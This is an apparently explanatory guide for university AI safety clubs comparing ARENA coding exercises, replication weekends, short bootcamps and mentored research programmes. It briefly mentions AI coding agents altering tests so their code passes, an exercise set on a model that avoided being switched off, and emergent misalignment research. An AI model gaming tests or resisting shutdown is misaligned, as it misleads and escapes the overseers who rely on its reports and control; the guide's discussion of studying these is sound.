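It also trains much of the second, reproducing the result, because the student writes code that finds the heads. But the notebook already specifies the model, the inputs and the measurements. A published paper often omits some of these details, and a student who has only filled in blanks hasn't practised working them out.

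Students get much less practice at finding weak points. The exercise uses random tokens to exclude meaning, so it can't show what happens when the text has meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that removing the heads that copy tokens from a larger model, Llama-2-7b, ruined its copying of nonsense but had little effect on its copying of English words, because it could still use other heads that copy meanings. A student could pass every test in the exercise and still wrongly conclude that induction heads do all the model's copying. The simple description of induction heads is also incomplete. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some of them also take account of what came before the repeated token.

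The exercise entirely leaves out the fourth ability, designing the next experiment, because the notebook's writer has already chosen all the experiments. An obvious next step would be to repeat the removal test with ordinary English words, but the exercise doesn't require the student to think of it.

ARENA's newer material handles the weak points better. The exercise set about the model that avoided being switched off mostly has students practise looking for innocent explanations for the model's behaviour. Another set includes an experiment that fails, and students have to work out why. The bootcamp also ends with a week for reproducing a paper or doing a small project, but a club that uses only the notebooks would have to organise its own. Some students go beyond the exercises by themselves. Kaieda removed an attention head from GPT-2, found that the model kept working, and set up experiments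 to investigate how it had compensated.

### When an AI system can write the code

Kaieda did this with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and asked it why a solution was correct when the notebook's hints didn't explain enough. That is a real improvement for a student with no teaching assistant. But the assistant can also fill in the blanks, and a test passes no matter who wrote the function. If students learn by building, they will learn very little when the assistant writes the code for them.

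ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without AI help. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall leans towards having more people use language models to get through the notebooks faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that the notebooks still offer things that a paper and a coding assistant do not, including checked code, a sensible order, and exercises on how experiments go wrong. He also warns that AI agents, though good at first drafts, may later alter the tests to make their code pass.

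A reasonable rule for a club would be that members write by hand any function that contains the idea of the lesson, such as attention or the induction score, and leave graphs and record-keeping to the AI assistant. The 2025 guide similarly recommends struggling with attention but copying the solution for logging results, which is useful to know but teaches no concept. Even researchers who leave all their programming to AI need to suspect a bug when all 144 heads score exactly zero, and writing the function once is good preparation for that.

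### Getting people to finish

The most common practical complaint is that students don't do the work. Students in some introductory fellowships left take-home notebooks unfinished, and Columbia's advanced fellowship leaves 24 of its 36 hours to independent work. Its participants chose a harder course knowing it had homework, which should help, but they also have to study for exams.

The 2025 guide expects people who study alone to be slower than bootcamp participants, who work on the exercises in pairs for six or seven hours a day. People working alone get stuck more often and can't take turns concentrating. ARENA participants estimated that learning the same material unsupervised would have taken them about nine weeks instead of four, and few students have nine free weeks. A commenter on the guide calculated that 20 days of material, at one day a week, would take nearly half a year, and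 considered that too long to put off a first project. At one day a fortnight, it would take 40 weeks. The time required is one reason some organisers want to replace exercises with research sprints, in which students spend about a week on one small question.

The simplest answer is to cover less of the material. Even in the bootcamp, participants never finish everything. In 2025 the interpretability week had nine days of material for five days of teaching. Kaieda suggests starting with the sets on building a transformer and the introduction to interpretability, then choosing by interest. The guide suggests that anyone thinking of working alone first try the preparatory exercises, the day on image networks and the day on transformers, to see how long they take.

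A partial version probably fits into a semester, judging by the hours one self-taught student logged. In *ARENA learning experience*, ziyuewang25 recorded 42.7 hours in total after skipping some parts. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* reports that the same student needed about 8 hours for a version of the induction-head search. At Columbia's pace of four and a half hours a week, that exercise would take almost two weeks. The whole fellowship has about as many working hours as five or six days of the bootcamp, so its leaders have to choose material carefully.

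Clubs can also have people code together during meetings, which solves the homework problem just as reading papers during meetings does. ARENA in 12 Weeks' *How the course works* sets out a plan for people who know Python but no machine learning. They form groups of two or three with no teaching assistant, read an explanation during the week, and meet for three or four hours to work through the official notebook on one shared screen, taking turns at the keyboard. The meetings total 36 to 48 hours. When they are stuck, they look at the solution, then work out the result again in their own words. Students without a club can look for partners in a channel that ARENA set up for study groups. One participant in the 2026 bootcamp thought its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than faster learning. A weekly meeting with two other people provides some of that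 and costs little.

When people code in pairs, one person can do the thinking while the other types, and both can rush. In *deco's quick takes*, deco found that ARENA's pace encouraged people to skim the reading to finish a notebook in a day, and got more out of going slowly, with flashcards and extra reading. A club can check for both problems with a technique from reading groups. In the last ten minutes, the leader draws a name, closes the notebook, and asks that person a question such as why the attention head looks 49 positions back and not 50.

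## The case for weekends and short bootcamps

Weekly courses lose participants as they go on. At AIS Collab Germany, an introductory course that runs mostly in online discussion groups, attendance in the winter 2023 round fell from about 90% to about 40% by week eight. The following summer it fell from 78% to 38%, then recovered to 48%. More than half of the students who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT groups' courses in 2022 also stopped coming. According to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, many participants named recent interpretability research as their favourite topic, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. A weekend course ends a day or two after it starts, so people have less time to drop out.

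This comparison is a little unfair to weekly meetings, because people who can't spare a weekend never sign up and so don't count as dropouts. *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*, an organiser's account of a two-week machine-learning bootcamp at Aalto University in Finland, says that requiring two weeks of full-time work made the pool of possible applicants small. Still, people who come on Saturday will probably be there on Sunday, so organisers can plan Sunday's work accordingly.

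Coding benefits from long sessions more than reading does. Suppose a student needs 25 minutes to start the software, load the model and remember what they have already tried on a bug. A ninety-minute weekly meeting leaves 65 minutes for debugging, so a bug that needs three hours of work takes three weeks to find. On a Saturday, the student sets up once and finds the bug by early afternoon.

Weekends also suit visitors. A researcher in San Francisco can't come to a club in Boston every Tuesday but might fly in once for two days.

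Student groups run three kinds of weekend. A retreat brings in visiting researchers for talks and conversation. At a replication weekend, everyone rebuilds a known result in code. At a hackathon, small teams have a day or two to build and present a project of their own.

### Retreats with visiting researchers

The MIT and Harvard groups ran two retreats in autumn 2022, attended by 85 different people, and now hold a joint weekend every semester. At the retreats, students in the introductory fellowship met research mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. The organisers reported that several participants at each retreat said they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field. They also thought the guests had accelerated several careers. These effects on career plans matter to a club,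 but they don't show whether anyone understood a paper better.

*Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student's account of the joint weekend in spring 2026, describes three days of talks, small-group discussions and one-to-one conversations. A speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a billion people under different kinds of regulation. Other speakers came from Redwood Research and from METR, which evaluates AI models. David Bau, a professor who runs an interpretability lab, advised the student to start a doctorate only when they had something they needed to teach others. On the second day, the student was thinking and talking from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day, and went home with a cold.

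Nobody in this account writes code, although the two groups have used past weekends for that. A retreat can instead help students develop research taste. A student who describes a planned experiment to someone from Redwood may learn in 15 minutes that it has been tried, or that its result would not change anyone's mind. This only works if the student arrives with a plan, so organisers could ask everyone to bring a half-page description of one.

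The best review of what people get from retreats covers effective altruism groups, not AI safety groups. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024) draws on feedback from 15 retreats and interviews with 11 organisers and 4 attendees. The feedback surveys generally took place on the last day, when attendees are tired and feel close to each other, which may affect their answers. Most of the value was social, especially closer friendships within the group, though attendees also often mentioned learning about the subject. People who had already been on a retreat got less out of another one, unless it had a specific aim such as career planning. The median university retreat had 15 attendees and received $2,061 from the fund that supported it, or very roughly $140 per person.

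An organiser of the 2022 retreats had argued earlier that year that retreats should perhaps be the top priority for university groups, but withdrew the argument in August 2023 because retreats had cost more than expected and each one needs a particular audience and purpose. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)* (Phosphorous, Davies and colleagues, 2023) announced a workshop that came closer to having both. It offered three days on AI policy in Washington, where many AI policymakers work.

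A more serious complaint, made by a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group, is that retreats can be manipulative. The risk is real when the main result is that people change their plans. The Carnegie Mellon student arrived wanting an academic career and met people who doubted it would have enough impact, given how soon they expected AI to automate research. They might be right, but it is hard to weigh that argument well at four in the morning among people you want to impress. Organisers could easily end the programme in the evening and leave career decisions for the following week.

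### Rebuilding a result in two days

MAIA does not publish a timetable for its replication workshops, so the plan below is only a sketch. It uses Redwood Research's study of how GPT-2 keeps track of names, which OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) gives as an example of a paper to replicate.

GPT-2 should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model scores every possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the students subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", because e³ is about 20. In an altered version of the sentence, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John" and the difference should be around −3.

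The students then look for the attention heads responsible. They run the altered sentence and replace one head's output at the last word with its output from the original sentence, as in the experiment on component 12. If the difference rises from −3 to −1.5, the replacement has closed a quarter of the gap, since (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25. They average this fraction over 100 pairs of sentences and repeat the measurement for all 144 heads.

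An organiser has to start a week or two ahead, choose the paper and reproduce the result alone. If the reproduction takes someone competent more than about four hours, the paper is too much for beginners in a weekend. The model should be public, and a full run should take minutes, because students will make mistakes and rerun everything many times. The starter code should load the model, generate the sentence pairs and record the outputs, but leave students to write the swap and the measurement.

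GPT-2 is small enough to run in a free online notebook. Anything much bigger needs rented machines, and somebody has to test the logins and turn on automatic billing. At a Finnish bootcamp, the prepaid credit ran out overnight during the project week, and several participants lost their runs and some data.

The organiser also needs a fallback, in this case a saved table of all 144 scores from the trial run. A pair still stuck on Sunday morning can interpret those scores instead of spending the whole weekend on one bug.

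| Time | What the pairs do |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 10 to 11 | Read the introduction and methods, then write down how many heads they expect to matter |
| 11 to 1 | Measure the score difference on the original and altered sentences |
| 2 to 5 | Write the swap, test it on one head, then run it on all 144 |
| Sunday, 10 to 12 | Compare their five highest-scoring heads with other pairs' and explain any disagreement |
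| 1 to 3 | Run one experiment that the starter code does not contain |
| 3 to 4 | Present for five minutes while another pair reruns their code |

This adds up to 11 hours, slightly less than eight ninety-minute meetings. Adding an evening session would be a mistake. *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days*, an account of a weekend in June 2022 when up to six people read through an introductory syllabus, puts the limit of real concentration at five or six hours a day. The organisers had planned to go on until 6 p.m., but everyone was finished by about 3.

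Sunday morning is probably the most useful part. Four pairs have written the same measurement separately, so if three pairs get the same top five heads and the fourth doesn't, there is a mistake to find. A good check is to replace a head's output with its own output from the same run. The score difference should not change, and if it does, the swap is changing something else.

For the afternoon experiment, students could test whether a high-scoring head carries the name itself or only its place in the sentence. They would take the head's output from "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and insert it into the altered sentence about Mary and John. The score for "Alice" should rise if the head carries the name, and the score for "Mary" should rise if it carries a place, such as "the first person mentioned". A group without an experienced researcher may not think of this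 test, so the organiser should have one or two such ideas ready, though this means doing that part of the research for them.

Teams at a hackathon have no known answer to check their results against. AI Safety Tracker, a listing site, lists a typical hackathon that Apart Research hosted in person and online over the weekend of 19 to 21 June 2026. Hackathons give students practice in choosing a question, which is the hardest part of research and which notebooks leave out. But a team that gets a surprising graph on Sunday afternoon has no time to find out whether it is a discovery or a bug, and a good presentation can make a bug look like a discovery. Students will get more from a hackathon once they have replicated something and seen how often their first result is wrong.

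### ARBOx, two weeks in Oxford

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) became an independent organisation in summer 2024 and works mainly with Oxford students. Its Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx) is the best-documented short bootcamp from a student group. The first edition ran from 6 to 17 January 2025, the second from 30 June to 11 July 2025, and the fourth from 28 June to 10 July 2026. All editions compress the ARENA course into two weeks, an idea OAISI credits to CaMLAB, a similar programme in Cambridge.

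The dates matter because students have few free fortnights. James Lester, OAISI's president, who worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third editions, points out that a two-week bootcamp fits between New Year and the start of Oxford's term. The full ARENA course would fit only in the summer.

A former teaching assistant has given a day-by-day outline of the second edition. The first week had a day each on image networks, transformers, the induction circuit and the name-tracking circuit from the Redwood paper. It ended with another interpretability topic, which the assistant could not remember but thought was probably sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts. The second week had two days on reinforcement learning, then three on a project. Each day had a morning lecture, a short expert talk over lunch, and pair programming for the rest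 of the time.

If those days were as long as ARENA's, at about six working hours each, the whole bootcamp took around 60 hours, compared with 36 for a semester of Columbia's technical fellowship. The three project days are the biggest difference. ARENA's notebooks mostly supply the training settings, such as how much each step adjusts the network's numbers, and give little practice in collecting or cleaning data. Participants who train their own model in the project have to decide on the settings and data themselves.

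The syllabus has changed slightly with the research. For the fourth edition, OAISI (2026) suggested replicating work on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. OAISI also planned a second stream for people going into communication, grant-making or running organisations, but dropped it.

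ARBOx is free, and OAISI provides lunch, accommodation for people from outside Oxford and sometimes help with travel. Applicants need basic linear algebra, Python and some knowledge of AI safety, for example from an introductory fellowship. For the first edition, OAISI also looked for people with a fairly strong technical background but no experience of transformers or interpretability (*Apply for ARBOx*, 2024). For the second, OAISI (2025) thought postgraduates and working professionals would fit best, though it also considered strong undergraduates. By the fourth, there were many more qualified applicants than places. Although a student group runs ARBOx, its participants are often well past the introductory fellowship, so a club that uses the same timetable with second-year undergraduates should expect to cover less.

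ARBOx's two-week length is a compromise. The former teaching assistant recommends it over ARENA because it offers much of ARENA's value in 40% of the time. Lester accepts that many participants get more than 40% of that value, but thinks most people with five free weeks would learn faster from ARENA. Of the 19 participants in the second edition who answered a survey, 14 were happy with the length, 5 wanted a longer course, and nobody wanted a shorter one. The survey did not reach people who could not spare two weeks.

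### Whether bootcamps ask too much of students

Organisers disagree about whether a university club should attempt this. The best record of their views is the 2024 poll in which a majority opposed putting hands-on work into introductory fellowships. Thirteen current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online that June, and seven groups then wrote accounts of what had worked for them. In August, about 15 organisers at a workshop voted on the poll's 21 claims, then discussed some of them.

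The vote was 5 to 3.5 against the claim that machine-learning bootcamps demand too much commitment from students to be worth running in university groups. It was 6 to 2 in favour of running the bootcamps as a few long, intense sessions instead of shorter weekly meetings.

The write-up states in its heading on the subject that advanced programmes like ARENA "aren't well suited for university groups", with the label "uncertain", although more voters had rejected that view than accepted it. The text below it explains that organisers disagreed, mainly because many groups struggle to keep participants. The discussion may have changed people's minds after the vote, or the write-up may reflect the written accounts more than the votes. Either way, anyone who reads only the heading will get the wrong idea of the poll.

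There were too few votes to settle much. The first claim drew only 8.5, and one person changing sides would have turned 3.5 to 5 into 4.5 to 4. The 6 to 2 vote for long sessions is slightly firmer, and it fits the argument about debugging. The organisers also broadly agreed that a club should run a bootcamp only if one of its organisers is confident they can help participants fix their code, which seems right.

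Two programmes outside student groups divided their time differently. The Finnish Center for Safe AI and Effective Altruism Finland ran the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp in summer 2025. Participants studied ARENA's notebooks remotely for five weeks, then spent a week together in Finland working on projects. About 80 people applied. All 13 who were offered places accepted, and the organisers reported a final cohort of 12. About half studied part-time, and the organisers concluded that requiring full-time study would have excluded some very talented people.

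Collaboration was hard during the remote weeks. Participants' time zones were up to 16 hours apart and they worked at different speeds, so they pair-programmed only a few times. They managed anyway, partly because they were unusually independent and partly because language models could answer many of their questions. The project week produced ten presentations. Running the exercises remotely and the project in person seems a sensible way to use a small budget, because exercises with known answers are much easier to do remotely than an open-ended project.

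It was also a lot of work. The two organisers, a doctoral student and an undergraduate at Aalto, had about a month to prepare after deciding to go ahead. Both had other commitments, which they advise against, and one of them paid for computing out of his own pocket until grant money arrived. A student club would probably have the same problems.

AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* keeps the long days of a bootcamp but spreads them over 14 Saturdays, from 9 to 5, between November 2026 and March 2027. Up to 12 people work through the ARENA sections that suit their goals, with an instructor there to help. The group also recommends three or four hours of study during the week. With an hour off for lunch, the Saturdays alone come to 98 hours, far more than ARBOx, and participants don't have to take time off work or miss lectures.

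Fourteen weeks is long enough for people to stop attending, so the programme takes a $300 deposit and returns it to those who complete their plan. Anyone for whom the deposit is a barrier can skip it without giving a reason. A student club might get a similar effect with a much smaller sum. The Saturdays are harder to copy, because students would have to give up most of their free days for a whole term.

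### How much people keep

The usual objection to weekends and short bootcamps is that people forget what they learn in a rush, and the organisers of the 2022 reading weekend named this as their main concern. They allowed three minutes to skim a reading that the syllabus expected to take 15, followed by seven minutes of discussion. That gave people a useful overview of the field, but three minutes is too short to find the weak point of an experiment. Replicating one result over two days is much less hurried, though someone who doesn't write a swap again for six months will probably have to look it up.

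Research on other short courses is mixed. Feldon and colleagues reported null effects of bootcamps and other short training for doctoral students in the life sciences. Word (2017) replied to their article in *When Do Workshops Work?*, which was written for people who run such workshops. Jordan, Corvellec and Wickes studied The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches coding to researchers, in *Short-format Workshops Build Skills and Confidence for Researchers to Work with Data*. The Carpentries' *Evidence of Carpentries' Impact on Learners* (2018) presents that paper as evidence of effects on skills and confidence six months to a year later. Jordan was the nonprofit's director of assessment, so the favourable result comes from inside the organisation.

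The null result comes from doctoral students in biology, who differ from undergraduates studying neural networks, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a bootcamp works because people enjoyed it. One possible explanation for the difference is that researchers who learn to handle data often have their own data to work on right away, while a student who returns from a replication weekend to problem sets and an exam has nothing to use the new skill on. *An international consensus* (2023), in which 30 experts from ten countries agreed on 14 recommendations for short courses in science and medicine, also starts from the view that unaddressed problems limit how well such courses work.

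Follow-up data on the AI safety programmes is only starting to appear. Lester warns that what participants report on the last day can be misleading, and OAISI has begun a six-month follow-up survey of its bootcamp. The Finnish organisers planned one after three months. Lester also thinks that much of ARBOx's value lies in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. Participants could keep these after forgetting the details of the exercises, but mainly if they act on them soon. During term, they can do so at OAISI's project evenings, which run from 5 to 9 every Thursday and offer a supply of project ideas.

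BlueDot, which runs online AI safety courses, could test concentrated time directly. It offers one course with the same content over either six days, at five hours a day, or six weeks, at five hours a week. If it randomly assigned willing applicants to the two versions and tested everyone six months later, the scores would show how much the faster pace reduces retention. A club can run a simpler test by inviting everyone back for an evening six weeks after a replication weekend, handing out the same starter code, and timing how long they take to write the swap again.

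## The case for learning research by doing it with a mentor

In a coding exercise or a replication weekend, someone else has already chosen the question, the model and most of the measurements. Supporters of early projects think that these choices are the hard part of research, and that students learn to make them by trying, badly at first, with an experienced person there to correct them.

Suppose a student wants to know whether a small language model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees. They ask it 200 arithmetic questions and it gets 160 right. After each right answer they reply "I think that's wrong", and the model changes its answer 60 times. The student concludes that the model gives in to pressure 37.5% of the time and plans to spend three weeks testing larger models. A mentor, an experienced researcher who advises the project, would probably ask how often the model changes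 its answer when the user just asks again. The student checks and finds that it does so 48 times out of 160, or 30%. Disagreement therefore adds only 7.5 percentage points, and the student has to rethink the three-week plan.

That conversation takes ten minutes. A notebook could teach the same lesson by including the second measurement, but then the student would not have to think of it.

Early projects also let students find out whether they like the work. SPAR (2023) gave this as a reason for encouraging university students to do AI safety research, along with the chance that they would contribute something useful. Someone who hates spending two weeks on a result that turns out to be a bug is better off finding that out in a part-time project than in the second year of a doctorate.

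### Replacing ARENA's exercises with sprints

A 2026 post, *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, sets out a programme based on this view. Its author has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, and is now a research manager at MATS, a full-time programme in Berkeley and London that pairs people with research mentors. The author complains that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests. Researchers have to set up their own computing, design experiments and judge whether they are worth running, all without such tests. The author thinks the field lacks these skills rather than the knowledge taught in ARENA's notebooks.

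The proposal would replace the exercises with four research sprints of one week each. An optional "Week Zero" would first cover practical matters such as estimating how much computing power an experiment needs, coding with AI assistants, running risky code in isolation, managing projects, and handling conflict in a team. The first two sprints would be on interpretability and evaluations. In the third, participants would study models deliberately trained to have a flaw. In the fourth, they would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software.

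Applicants would need to know the material in ARENA's existing notebooks, which an automated quiz could check. The author imagines a university running a single week on interpretability and admitting people who score at least 80% on 30 questions about four notebooks. People currently at MATS would each mentor for a week. The author had found it hard to lead a three-month project and thinks one week is a safer way to learn to mentor. Participants would have to share what they produced, so that other programmes could judge the work itself. The author also suspects that ARENA mostly identifies people who would have done well anyway, but the argument for one-week sprints doesn't depend on that.

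Many of the replies were about how much help participants would need. A member of ARENA's staff liked the idea of more week-long sprints but thought that a less structured programme would probably need more involvement from teaching assistants, at least if early-stage people were to benefit. Another commenter predicted that, without this help, each group would redo parts of the notebooks because participants would be rusty in some of the four subjects, and would spend hours fixing software problems. With only a week per subject, the commenter thought, organisers would have to hand out very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals, or people would feel lost. This is a serious difficulty, because an organiser who does that has made many of the decisions that the sprint was supposed to leave to the students.

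The entry requirement drew objections too. The ARENA staff member expected four weeks of sprints to work better than four weeks of exercises for people who already knew the material, but doubted that enough such people would apply, since people generally struggle to get through the notebooks alone. Lester, who worked on the Oxford bootcamp, wanted sprints to follow a course like ARENA, not replace it.

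The author answered that nobody needs all the notebooks. As a participant, they had seen only two of the five large interpretability notebooks, but could later help others with the rest after skimming the beginnings. They also said that ARENA's participants are not beginners and that most could do a solid sprint without taking the course first. That may be true of ARENA, but the argument is weaker for student groups, whose members are often beginners. Someone who has just finished an introductory fellowship would need both the notebooks and the extra supervision.

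The most favourable reply came from someone who had completed both ARENA and MATS. They thought most of ARENA's really valuable content would fit into a week, and that solving its exercises had not helped their later research much. They had benefited more from the confidence they gained and the people they met. They would rather learn a technique when a project requires it, and guessed that learning the core of one of ARENA's weeks would take about a week. This testimony is useful, but someone who has completed both programmes cannot easily judge how they would have managed without the first.

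ARENA still teaches skills first. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists its October and November 2026 round and describes the course as preparation for research programmes.

### How much to learn before starting

The proposal cites Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS. Nanda recommends learning the bare minimum as fast as possible and the rest by doing research. In the September 2025 update of his advice, he allows at most a month of full-time preparation, or about 200 hours. He says academic types in particular often spend months reading papers before they write any code, and he tells them not to.

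By the end of the month, a student should understand a few standard techniques well enough to program them on a small model like GPT-2, with as much help from documentation and AI models as they like. These techniques include swapping a component's output between runs and training linear probes. One practice exercise is to make a model more cheerful. The student generates 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. They add the difference to the model's activations while it writes, then ask another model to rate how happy the text seems. The result depends heavily on how much of the difference they add, so they have to try several amounts.

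The student then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They shouldn't worry about whether the question is original or important. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried and what they would do differently. Later projects run in sprints of one or two weeks, and after each sprint the student moves on unless the project looks really promising.

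Nanda orders the skills by how quickly a student finds out whether they did well. A bug in the code often shows up within minutes, but it can take months to learn that a question was not worth asking. He therefore tells beginners not to worry about research taste yet and to borrow someone else's, by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for an idea. He warns that novices often become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. A mentor can press them to drop a project that isn't working, which Nanda considers one of the most valuable things he does for the people he supervises. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

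He wrote most of this for people without a mentor, though. If he is right about the order, students can do their first throwaway projects with little expert help, and a club that knows only one or two researchers should save those researchers' time for helping students choose questions.

His 200-hour limit is less useful to a club than his list of techniques. Columbia's technical fellowship takes 36 hours a semester, so a student would need more than five semesters to reach the limit, and hardly any student who learns only through a club will. A student who can program the techniques on the list and explain them correctly is ready to start research, however long that took.

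The advice also suits interpretability better than some other subjects. Nanda calls it unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments need little computing power and give results quickly. A student who wants to test whether debate helps human judges has to recruit the judges, which alone could take more than five days. They could start with a smaller version that uses language models as judges, though human and model judges have responded differently to debate.

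### Whether a student group should host research

Supervising student research might not take much of an expert's time. Students at Oxford founded a technical AI safety group in January 2022, and within months it was supervising student research projects that it called Labs. The founders reported that Labs seemed effective for developing students and producing research, and that each took about one hour a week of an expert's time. A researcher unwilling to teach a course might agree to supervise a project for an hour a week.

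The founders' published summary gave attendance figures for their talks and sign-ups for their introductory course, but no figures for what the Labs produced. They later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the summary and that their objectives had changed significantly, and they made the longer document behind it private. The note doesn't specifically mention Labs, so it isn't an admission that the projects failed, but the original claim isn't a sound basis for planning a programme either.

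The mentored projects at Harvard and MIT that autumn were a similar attempt. In the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects of one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organisers planned the programme late in the term and launched it in late October, so most participants did not do much research. This is stronger evidence against starting late than against mentoring, because a project that begins in week eight of a semester soon runs into exams.

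The same organiser thought most of the value of the projects was in what students learned, except in a few where a mentor had in effect taken on an assistant for work already under way. When pitching some of the projects, the organiser told students that the results would probably not help with AI safety but that the work would teach them research skills. Other clubs should do the same, because a student who expects to make a discovery may otherwise see an ordinary first project as a failure.

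The University of Southern California organiser who asked about reading meetings also asked whether to let students lead projects, with perhaps an hour a week or less of advice from someone senior. The Harvard organiser replied that an hour a week with a group sounded like plenty, but that organisers without experienced mentors should teach machine-learning skills instead, which seemed almost as valuable and much easier to do well. The Harvard organiser thought students would get little out of projects they had thought up themselves, and that a badly mentored project could frustrate them enough to put them off the group or AI safety altogether.

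The Oxford and Harvard organisers agreed about the hour with a mentor. Nanda's advice on what to do when nobody can provide it seems to conflict with Harvard's, but much of the conflict disappears once project length is taken into account. If a three-day project with no mentor goes wrong, the student loses three days and can spend an hour working out why, whereas a team that spends a semester on a bad question has much more reason to be discouraged.

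Georgia Tech's group struggled to find mentors. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, no professor there was actively interested in AI safety, and for a long time only the most involved members, mainly organisers, did any research. The group also couldn't rely on sending people to SPAR, the remote mentoring programme, because it filled up quickly. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) now advise groups to look for talented people during the introductory fellowship and invest heavily in them, which is one way to ration scarce mentors.

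Of the organisers polled in 2024, seven agreed that research projects are generally a good activity after the introductory course, and five disagreed. *AI safety university organizing* reports that groups which had tried in-house research had at most mixed success. Some organisers argued that a club has no particular advantage in teaching basic research skills unless it has very capable graduate students, and that universities often offer undergraduates better first research opportunities. The consensus was that clubs should generally refer members to SPAR, MATS or MARS (a mentoring programme based in Cambridge), which would free the clubs to run activities that only a local group can.

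According to the same guide, clubs struggle to attract graduate students. Some organisers thought the best way to interest them was to offer a leadership or mentoring role, such as running a research team. A club that hosts no research has one fewer role to offer the graduate students it would need as mentors.

### How SPAR and MARS work

SPAR began as a research programme run by student groups. It started at UC Berkeley, and in autumn 2023 groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran it together for students around the world. The first wave that season had 18 projects. By pooling mentors, the groups could offer a student in one city a project with a researcher in another. Kairos later took over the programme and has since made it five times as large.

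SPAR projects last three months, and mentors propose them and review applications. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has completed MATS, so many are probably only a few years ahead of the people they advise. For the autumn 2026 round, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, lists the mentor's commitment as 2 to 10 hours a week. The minimum is twice the time the Oxford founders said a Lab needed.

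In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, and most required 5 to 20 hours a week from each participant. Over the 13 weeks from February to May, that comes to 65 to 260 hours. The mentors came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute, and from several universities.

The programme is still growing fast. In autumn 2025, SPAR had more than 80 projects and expected to take over 200 people. A year later, Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500, which would require at least 200 projects at the same ratio of about 2.5 people per project. Finding that many experienced mentors is difficult, and Kairos plans to hire research managers to support the newer ones. A student who joins SPAR may not work with a famous researcher, but that may not matter much for a first project, because a late-stage doctoral student can also ask useful questions,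 such as how often the model changes its answer when nobody disagrees.

MARS, run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, is smaller and begins in person. The Hub planned more than 20 projects for the fifth round, in 2026. According to the Effective Altruism listing for that round, teams have two to four people, which suggests roughly 40 to 80 participants, or a few more. Each team has a mentor from an organisation such as Redwood Research or Anthropic, as well as a research manager.

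According to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V*, participants prepare for two to four weeks, meet for a week in July, and then work remotely for eight to ten weeks, until October at the latest. They should expect to spend 8 to 15 hours a week on the project, or more. Meeting first should make remote collaboration easier than it was at the Finnish bootcamp. The Hub pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and gives each team at least $2,000 for computing. Much of the work falls in the summer, which suits students who can't spare 15 hours a week during term.

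Some projects lead to publications. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub said in 2025 that earlier participants had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. A paper co-authored with a mentor shows that the project worked, but not which decisions the student made.

MATS is a bigger commitment. Its *Autumn 2026* programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December, during term at most universities. A student would usually have to take leave to attend, so for most club members it makes more sense to apply after graduating.

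### Who gets a place

Referring members elsewhere works only if the other programmes accept them. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. That is 12 for each of its 500 places, or somewhat fewer if Kairos accepts well over 500 people. Larkin repeats a May 2026 estimate that part-time remote programmes accept close to 20% of applicants, which now looks too optimistic for SPAR. Kairos says many of the additional applications are weaker, so a well-prepared student's chances are better than the ratio suggests.

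Applicants also crowd into the same projects. According to SPAR, its most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. SPAR advises people to apply to many projects and labels those with fewer applications. A club can make referrals much more useful by holding an evening where members go through the project list together and an older student who has been through SPAR reads their applications and points out projects they have overlooked.

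Mentored programmes do little for a first-year student who has never done research, because mentors have stronger applicants to choose from. One defender of in-house projects, writing about the University of Chicago's group, argued that giving such students their first research experience is among the most valuable things the group does. The writer thought it could qualify a student to join an AI safety organisation about a year sooner, though the whole process would probably still take three years or more. These figures are guesses, but the argument has become stronger as mentored programmes have filled up.

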